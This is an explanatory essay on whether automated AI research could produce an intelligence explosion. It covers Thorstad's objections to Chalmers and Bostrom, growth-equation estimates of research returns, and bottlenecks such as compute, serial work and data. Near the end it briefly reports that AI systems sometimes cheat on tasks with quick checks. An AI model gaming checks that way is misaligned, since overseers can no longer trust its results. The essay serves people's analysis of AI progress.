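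Thorstad first argues that growth this fast for this long would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen starts with a low probability and requires strong evidence. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that it fits a few suggestive facts, isn't enough. He illustrates the danger of extending a trend with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 implied that population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

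This reason is a rule about how to weigh evidence, so no measurement of AI could refute it. Thorstad's other four reasons are empirical, though the evidence for them varies.

One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Chip designers, for instance, kept up steady progress between 1971 and 2014 only by multiplying their research effort, as productivity fell eighteenfold. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them, so replacing human researchers with machines won't prevent it. That is right, but research output can still rise if the number and skill of researchers grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity.

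Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. This goes further than his example supports, since a process that becomes ten times as fast has not halted. Researchers would need to measure how much real bottlenecks limit progress.

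Chalmers and Thorstad agree that physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that circuits give off, will eventually stop any growth. They disagree about how far away those limits are, and showing that limits exist doesn't settle that question.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence improves more slowly than hardware. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, and anyone who thinks that intelligence increases in proportion has to explain in what sense computers became that much more intelligent.

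Few people would defend that figure, but the evidence from games is less clear than it looks. Chess ratings are logarithmic by design, so a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 to about a hundred to one. When a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Chalmers's point about scales works against both sides here, because Thorstad can fairly ask why odds of winning should be the right measure, and his opponents can ask the same about ratings.

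### His answers to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad calls Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average human the "observational argument". He objects that it is a single observation, and that it comes from the first years of computing, before researchers had made the easiest improvements. It can't show that the gains would continue through a long series of machines, so a sceptic can accept that the proportionality thesis was true in Turing's day.

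The comparison also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Chalmers could avoid this by talking only about design ability, but then the example would work only if Turing was slightly better at design than the average person and his machines were much better at it than he was. The first claim is not obvious, and it is not obvious that his machines could design anything. These objections, which are mostly about logic, are convincing. They remove Chalmers's only historical evidence for proportionality but do not show that proportionality is false.

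Thorstad examines each of Bostrom's five reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Three describe plausible improvements. Engineers might simplify the first simulated brain so that it runs faster, train a system on a whole library, or buy more hardware. Thorstad replies that such gains need not last long enough to cause an explosion. Humanity already has the contents of the Library of Congress, for example, and has gained only a limited amount from them. The other two reasons are that one clever software insight might be enough, and that a system might improve rapidly once it can apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad regards these as restatements of the hypothesis. He objects that Bostrom has the burden of proof and has not supplied enough evidence for any of the five.

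In his historical argument, Bostrom supposed that roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months, in line with past progress in hardware and software. If so, each additional unit of capacity takes less effort than the last, and recalcitrance is falling, as the model requires. Thorstad objects on empirical grounds that the effort was not constant, as the eighteenfold increase in chip research shows, and that hardware capacity is not intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

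The first of these corrections would not be enough without the other. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. By 2014, eighteen times the effort was adding about three million times as many transistors a year, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence is measured in transistors, recalcitrance was still falling steeply. But if intelligence rose in a straight line over the same period, as chess ratings did, eighteen times the effort was producing the same yearly gain, and recalcitrance had risen eighteenfold. Whether the history of chips supports Bostrom or Thorstad depends on the unit of intelligence, and neither has shown that his unit is the right one.

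### What defenders can reply

Chalmers had already answered an objection like Thorstad's in his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had argued that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must exceed the last by at least δ. This keeps the argument valid but leaves open whether machines can go on producing successors that meet the definition. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

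McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit, and Chalmers answers this objection better. He needs an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+, and a small extension is enough. After that, he expects the more intelligent systems to think of new methods.

Chalmers also had a fallback in case intelligence soon hits a ceiling. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even ignoring the number of people, that is about 158 million times faster. He thought the gap between such a being and us would be at least as large as the one between a human and a dog. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who says that diminishing returns would make AI harmless or unimportant. But Chalmers gives up the original claim here, because he had stipulated in 2010 that greater speed alone does not count as greater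 intelligence.

Another reply is that Thorstad attacks an unusually strong hypothesis. Chalmers's third premise allows decades for the step to superintelligence, and a system that improved by 17% a year would become 100 times as capable in thirty years. The rate of improvement would not have to rise, but it would have to hold for all thirty years, which Thorstad also doubts. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics that Tom Davidson co-wrote, separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that rapid self-improvement could still change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety.

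Defenders can also accept that ideas get harder to find but argue that the AI workforce would grow fast enough to compensate. How much a larger workforce would add is uncertain. In a discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson's co-author compared making copies of one talented engineer, Ava, with hiring more people from a limited pool, where each new recruit is likely to be worse than the last. A commenter replied that a company staffed by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. Both effects are plausible, and we can't tell from the thought experiment which is larger.

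Thorstad is not entirely consistent about how much he claims. In the abstract of his working paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he changed this to "undersupported", but also wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. His arguments better support the milder word. He shows that Chalmers and Bostrom did not establish that growth would continue through many generations of machines, and he gives some reasons to expect it to slow, but he doesn't estimate how quickly. In the table of shrinking gains above, that rate determines whether growth stops at 1.21 times the starting point or at 17,000 times.

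The burden of proof also depends on what the belief is used to justify. Chalmers argued in 2012 that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. Thorstad could agree and still resist larger claims of urgency. If AI improves slowly, he argues, safety work based on today's systems may be irrelevant to later ones, and future generations will know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

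## Whether better AI researchers outrun the growing difficulty of research

Thorstad objected that good ideas become harder to find, and defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis replied that AI researchers might multiply fast enough to compensate. In the equation economists use to model this, the outcome depends on one ratio, r. If AI systems do all AI research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Most published estimates of r for AI software are above 1, but few are precise enough to rule out values below 1.

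### The growth equation

The equation comes from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, it takes this form:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour, human or automated. (Some versions add a constant, which only sets the units.)

The exponent λ describes how the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers because they duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports this effect in virtually every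 field studied.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The growth rate of technology rises with the amount of research labour and falls as past progress accumulates. If the amount of labour stayed constant, growth would slow for any β above zero. Technology has kept growing nonetheless. According to Ord, Jones's explanation was that better technology allowed the population to grow exponentially, which in turn drove further technological progress.

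Full automation would replace that growing population with AI systems. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI researchers use computing. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many of these researchers, so E doubles too. The top of the fraction then rises by a factor of 2^λ and the bottom by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ ÷ β is above 1. Replacing E with a multiple of A in the original equation gives dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 under the same condition.

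The example of the AI researchers who took a year to double their own efficiency is a special case with λ = 1. If each doubling requires one and a half times as much work as the last, β is about 0.58 and r is about 1.7. If each requires three times as much, β is about 1.6 and r is about 0.63.

The step from A to E is less secure if A measures training efficiency, because more efficient training produces more capable systems, not more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. As long as people still do part of the research, E also rises by less than A, so an r above 1 isn't enough.

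### The size of the first jump

Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run an automated workforce of 2 million to 200 million, with 20 million as the central figure. How much this would speed up research depends heavily on λ. Going from 5,000 researchers to 20 million is a 4,000-fold increase, which would make research about 28 times as fast if λ is 0.4, 4,000 times as fast if λ is 1, and about 110,000 times as fast if λ is 1.4. At the highest of these speeds, a year of progress would take less than five minutes.

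The last of these figures is not credible. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the equation puts no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. Even an unlimited number of excellent researchers would have to make some discoveries in sequence and wait for experiments to finish. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year.

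The jump happens once, and what follows depends on r. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If better software caused the entire fall, an automated workforce on fixed hardware would grow 100-fold in between eight months and two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so the growth would actually take longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

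### What the history of chips shows

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured fishing out across a range of industries, products and firms. In all of them, research effort rose steeply while research productivity fell. Their best-known case is the chip industry, where they found the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an article on an earlier version of the study, puts the decline in productivity at about 6.8% a year.

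For chips, the same numbers give an r of about 5, so they don't show that r is below 1. Density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, or about 21 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density. Progress didn't accelerate dramatically because the designers were people. The equation implies that it would have accelerated if chips had been able to do the designers' work and the number of designers had risen in proportion to density.

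The figure of 5 is probably too high for an explosion driven by labour alone. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom's team measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as researchers, and that r is lower when only labour increases.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the website of an American economics think tank, objects to the word "harder". It says the later researchers were doubling the density of chips that were already 32 million times as dense as those of the early 1970s, so they unsurprisingly needed more people. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the equation. Ideas get harder to find in any field where β is above zero, and an automated research effort slows down only if β is also above λ.

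Progress takes more research effort as the easier discoveries are used up, but it remains achievable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that, for technology as a whole, fitting a century of progress into a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, or nearly one doubling a year. In the paper's conservative scenario, effort grows by a factor of 10 million in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

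### Estimates of r for AI software

When software quality (A) and research effort (E) both grow at steady rates, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. So r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E, which is the number of times software quality doubles each time effort doubles. r can therefore be estimated from historical data, although that research was done by people rather than AI.

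Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took this approach in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), comparing how quickly efficiency had doubled in particular areas of AI with how quickly research inputs had grown. They found values of r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r for computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues had estimated it for computer chess in 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these results with a new estimate.

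| Source | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
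| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, measured research effort by the number of papers published in each area. They had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they assumed it had improved at a constant rate. Their ranges are 90% intervals, and only the one for language models lies entirely above 1.

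They also tried a method based on OpenAI's inputs, which gives a less favourable result. By their figures, the company's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year between 2022 and 2025, and its staff at 0.85. (A rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.) They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, so if staff get the remaining third, total research input grew at about 1.15. Training efficiency grew at about 1.1, which makes r about 0.96. This estimate doesn't account for what happens if compute stops growing.

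Tadepalli divides an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 by a growth rate of 0.86 for staff at AI companies, which gives a ratio slightly above 1. The ratio was above 1 in 56% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, examined the work of Erdil and colleagues on chess and other kinds of software. It concluded that the returns might be high enough for explosive growth but that the evidence was not conclusive. That conclusion still seems right, because the newer estimates do not narrow the range enough to change it.

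### From r to a timetable

An r above 1 implies acceleration, but how fast progress accelerates depends on λ − β. As an example, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

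They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency. A tenfold increase in the growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings. Rounded up to nine, these take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Suppose instead that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so that r is 0.8 and the difference is −0.2. This r is close to the estimate for computer chess. Each doubling now takes about 15% longer than the last (a factor of 2^0.2).

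| Doubling | Months it takes if λ − β = 0.39 | Total months so far | Months it takes if λ − β = −0.2 | Total months so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 7.8 | 30.3 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 49.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 13.6 | 75.1 |

After nine doublings, software quality is 512 times its starting level in both cases. The slowing process takes a little over six years to get there, and by then its growth rate has fallen by about 70%, but a gain that large in that time would still matter a great deal.

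In the accelerating case, software quality in the equation becomes infinite after about 19 months, less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues accept that physical and computational limits must eventually push r below 1. The ninth doubling would also take only about two weeks, while training a leading model from scratch now takes around three months.

The example leaves out the initial jump by assuming that the first doubling takes as long as it does with today's human researchers. Including the jump would shorten every step, and a slower starting pace would lengthen them. If training efficiency only triples each year, the figure in an older estimate, the first doubling takes about 7.6 months and the 17 months become 29.

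### Why λ matters separately

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This conflicts with the usual assumption that researchers duplicate some of one another's work, which puts λ at 1 or below. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses 0.4. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio is more reliable.

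Steady historical growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so lowering λ means lowering β in proportion. If λ is cut to 1, β has to fall from 1.01 to about 0.72. The value of r is still 1.39, but progress becomes ten times as fast after 23 months instead of 17. Cutting λ to 1 and leaving β at 1.01 would wrongly reduce r to about 0.99, and the explosion would disappear.

If λ is 0.4, as in *GATE*, β has to be about 0.29, and the tenfold speed-up takes about four and a half years. It also requires AI software's efficiency to double 30 times instead of 8.5, which is about a billionfold increase. A limit on efficiency high enough to allow the 17-month explosion could easily stop this one. Doubt about λ is therefore little reason to lower r, but it suggests that 17 months is too short.

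### How the data could mislead

The growth rate of efficiency is the most disputed input. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Dividing each by the staff growth Tadepalli uses, about 2.4-fold a year, gives very different values of r.

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.47 |
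| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 1.07 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.28 |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 2.68 |

Tadepalli finds that learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning everything else in the model combined. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. In this model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

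The difference between small and large models in the table suggests that these estimates are biased. AI companies were adding compute rapidly throughout the period the estimates cover, and some software improvements bring large gains only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps much more at high levels of training compute than at low ones. Counting all of these gains as software progress makes the estimate of r too high for a world in which compute stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill suggest separating the two influences with experiments, for example by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

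Estimates that cover only initial training have the opposite bias, because developers also improve models after that stage and give them better tools and ways of using them. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates of r leave out these gains, and including them would raise r. Both biases may well be large, and there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

Counting papers or authors measures research effort poorly, because ideas cross between fields. For example, many language models use "residual connections", links that let information skip parts of a network, and this technique draws heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only language papers would miss the people who developed it, but adding every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work.

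Leaving some researchers out of the count doesn't affect r if their numbers grew at the same rate as those counted, since r depends only on growth. The omission matters more for estimates based on company staff. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the growth of effort and raise r. However, academic ideas may contribute little if they fail at the scale on which companies work. Company headcounts also include people who do no research. If their numbers grew faster than the number of researchers, research effort grew more slowly than headcount, and the estimate of r is again too low.

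### Efficiency and intelligence

All these estimates treat better software as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If they couldn't, making AI researchers more capable helps research more than the equation implies, and the true r is higher than these estimates.

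Even as a measure of numbers, A usually measures the wrong kind of efficiency. The size of an automated workforce depends on the computing needed to run a model, but most estimates of r use the computing needed to train one. Tadepalli found one direct estimate of efficiency in running models, which showed it growing at a continuous rate of 1.17 a year on a test of graduate-level science questions. With the same growth in staff, that gives an r of 1.36. Because the figure comes from a few models over a short period, Tadepalli averaged it with three estimates from training, which lowered r to 1.07.

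Measuring intelligence directly could move r in either direction. Suppose that the intelligence of AI systems has doubled only half as often as their efficiency. An r of 1.39 for efficiency would then become about 0.7 for intelligence, and progress would seem likely to slow. But if a researcher who is twice as intelligent is worth four ordinary ones, each doubling of intelligence doubles the effective workforce twice, and r returns to about 1.39. If such a researcher is worth only two, r stays at about 0.7 and progress slows. Ho and Whitfill report that there is very little data on which value is closer to the truth.

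## What could hold back automated research

Estimates of r are relevant to an explosion only if AI systems do all AI research and adding more of them always speeds it up. Either condition could fail. People may have to keep doing some tasks, compute for experiments may run short, some steps can't start until others finish, and AI systems may lack data to learn from.

### Tasks left to humans

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies to any task that AI can't take over. If AI makes 95% of a research project instantaneous while people do the remaining 5% at their old pace, the whole project becomes at most twenty times as fast. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this rule, known in computer design as Amdahl's law, to scientific progress:

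greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job gets done only about 65% faster. If AI makes 95% of the work 100 times as fast, the whole job gets done about 17 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI would raise that to 20 times.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law includes the first two factors but assumes that no bottleneck can be worked around. In practice, a laboratory can often make up for a scarce resource by using more of a plentiful one. If only a senior researcher can judge which of twenty experiments is the most promising, AI workers may be able to run all twenty.

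Tadepalli allows for this. In his model, if people must do a share h of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for missing work on others. If σ is 0, extra work on one task never makes up for another, and an h of 5% gives the twentyfold limit again. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which raises the limit to about 2,200-fold. But that value comes from *GATE*, a model of the whole economy, and may not fit AI research. The human share can also shrink. If it falls from 5% to 1%, even the strictest limit rises from 20 to 100.

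The main sceptical case comes from Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies the estimates of r, and his colleague Christopher Tonetti. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that in the United States, machine productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving humans to rapidly improving machines. According to a Princeton summary (2026), automation accounts for around half of past economic growth, but it can also create bottlenecks and spread capital thin. The tasks that people still do are the "weak links" of the paper's subtitle, and on this evidence an economy can automate a great deal without explosive growth.

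*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines when feedback could overcome diminishing returns to research. In its model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, so better chips help software research and better software helps chip research. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough.

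In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, the same economists calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward that point as automating a task in the production of final goods. In another calculation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere produces a singularity within six years.

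Both calculations leave out bottlenecks. They assume that a given percentage increase in AI workers always has the same percentage effect, however many there already are. With 13% of tasks automated, each doubling of AI workers adds about 9% to the effective workforce, and the scarcity of humans never reduces that gain. Davidson and colleagues say they think bottlenecks are important. They answer the sceptics with a separate result, that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

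If the bottleneck keeps shrinking, this answers Thorstad's claim that a single bottleneck would halt an explosion, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck will keep shrinking. Chan and colleagues note that there are no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone, about 65% for the chip technology loop and about 80% for the chip production loop. These figures are a research group's judgements, not measurements. The chip production loop has the best odds, but it depends on building factories.

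### Compute for experiments

Even if AI systems could do every research task, they would still need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute for their experiments, and note that AI companies often use much of their compute for experiments. In a software-driven explosion, a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

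How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can replace more experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, again written σ. Suppose researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute. If companies respond by using about 20% more compute per researcher, σ is 2, and if they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, they don't change the mix, just as a taxi firm wouldn't buy a second car for each driver if cars became cheaper.

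Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine compute for experiments (K) and research labour (L) in a standard formula:

research effort = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight γ describes the importance of compute. The table gives the effect of increasing labour alone when compute and labour have equal weight.

| Increase in research labour | Effort if σ = 0 | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
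|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, as usual. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, r has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, no r is high enough, and an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves.

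The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year and includes staff numbers, wages, the price of computing and the compute available for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimate is 2.58, so compute and labour look like good substitutes.

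Their other calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide a company's research compute by the compute it spends on training, which gives the number of experiments it can run at nearly full scale. This gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

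The same history supports opposite conclusions because calculations became cheaper while full-scale experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the leading model comes to need 1,000 times as many calculations, an experiment at that scale costs 100 times as much. Compute takes a growing share of research spending whichever price is used. If compute is priced by the calculation, it was getting cheaper, and companies seem to have chosen it in place of labour. If it is priced by the experiment, it was getting more expensive, and companies seem to have paid because they couldn't do without the experiments.

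Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, but the calculation is supposed to show how companies chose that number. They say that the result could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 has better data behind it, but it falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1 rather than above it. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation also changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

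AI researchers might escape the compute constraint by learning more from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a company could run 1,000 of them with the compute needed for one full-scale test. The number of useful tests would still stop growing, however, unless the AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large-scale results from small ones. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small scales already work and that further research might improve them. They call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems fair.

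### Work that has to be done in sequence

Two research teams can make the same discovery, so doubling the number of teams may not double progress the way a second identical factory can double a company's output. The λ in the growth equation accounts for some of this duplication, but Ho and Whitfill pointed out that the equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers it implausible that adding researchers could speed up progress without limit. However many of today's engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good simulator of the production line would let them run more of the tests at once. Trammell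 calls such aids "parallelization technology", a term that also covers tools for coordinating teams of AI agents. The quality of this technology at any given time limits how many researchers can usefully work together.

Whether an explosion happens depends on how fast that limit rises. Suppose that λ = 1 and β = 0.72 in the growth equation, and that the AI workforce doubles whenever software quality does. If the limit also doubles, progress accelerates as before. If the limit rises by less than that but by more than about 65%, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. At about 65%, growth is only exponential, and below that it slows down. In all these cases, r is about 1.39. Trammell accepts that an r below 1 still rules out a software explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to show that one will happen.

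Some steps in AI research must happen in sequence, because training consists partly of calculations that depend on earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or other technical advances. The length of training runs limits the speed of each round of improvement for the same reason. A company couldn't skip the sequence by testing every possible setting of a network at once. Even if each of a network's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store or test.

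Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and make use of one another's results. This is easier for AI systems because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records of experiments. Trammell expects this to bring a large, one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. After that, the limit on that number would rise only as fast as the technology improved.

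Trammell thinks that this technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, and he doesn't claim that its limits will prevent or even delay an explosion. Hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

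### Many average researchers and one exceptional one

Large numbers of researchers can make up for limited ability in some kinds of work. Suppose an average researcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem. If 1,000 of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. But if the problem is beyond all of them, their numbers make no difference. Someone must also recognise the right answer among thousands of wrong ones, which may take as much ability as finding it.

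The attempts also have to be independent, but copies of one AI model, like the copies of Ava, share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him about it. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

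Having many researchers helps most on problems whose answers they can find and easily check. They are less able to replace an exceptional researcher at choosing a direction that will take years to prove right.

### Data and feedback

AI systems have learned largely from internet text and human experts' examples. Chan and colleagues report that internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Experts may also struggle to give useful examples to systems that are better than they are.

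Developers can avoid both problems in mathematics and programming. A model writes many attempts at a proof or a program, a computer checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. Developers can generate as much of this data as their chips allow, so overcoming the data shortage takes more compute.

This works because checking is quick. If each round of attempts and checks takes a minute, a model can go through 1,440 rounds in a day. If each round requires a week-long experiment on living cells, the same number takes more than 27 years. A laboratory can test many samples at once, but it has to wait for each week's results before it can use them to plan the next experiment.

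Chan and colleagues place AI research near the favourable end, since AI agents can quickly test changes to software and keep the ones that help. This is true of small experiments, but if researchers can only judge a change by training a leading model with it, AI research gets feedback as slowly as biology does, and may cost more. Quick checks can also reward the wrong thing. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks, and that systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive in real work.

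### Why efficiency may be the tighter limit

How much the tasks that still need humans limit automated research depends on how fast AI takes them over. Tadepalli tries to measure whether this is happening fast enough for an intelligence explosion. He defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the research output it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other.

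Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, which can do half of all research tasks. If the AI researchers become ten times as efficient but can't do any new tasks, the tasks left to humans soon limit the pace of research. If a new model can do all the tasks but isn't more efficient, the company still has only 1,000 AI researchers, now spread over twice as much work.

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. The ratio for efficiency is his estimate of r, which compares growth in efficiency with growth in staff at AI companies.

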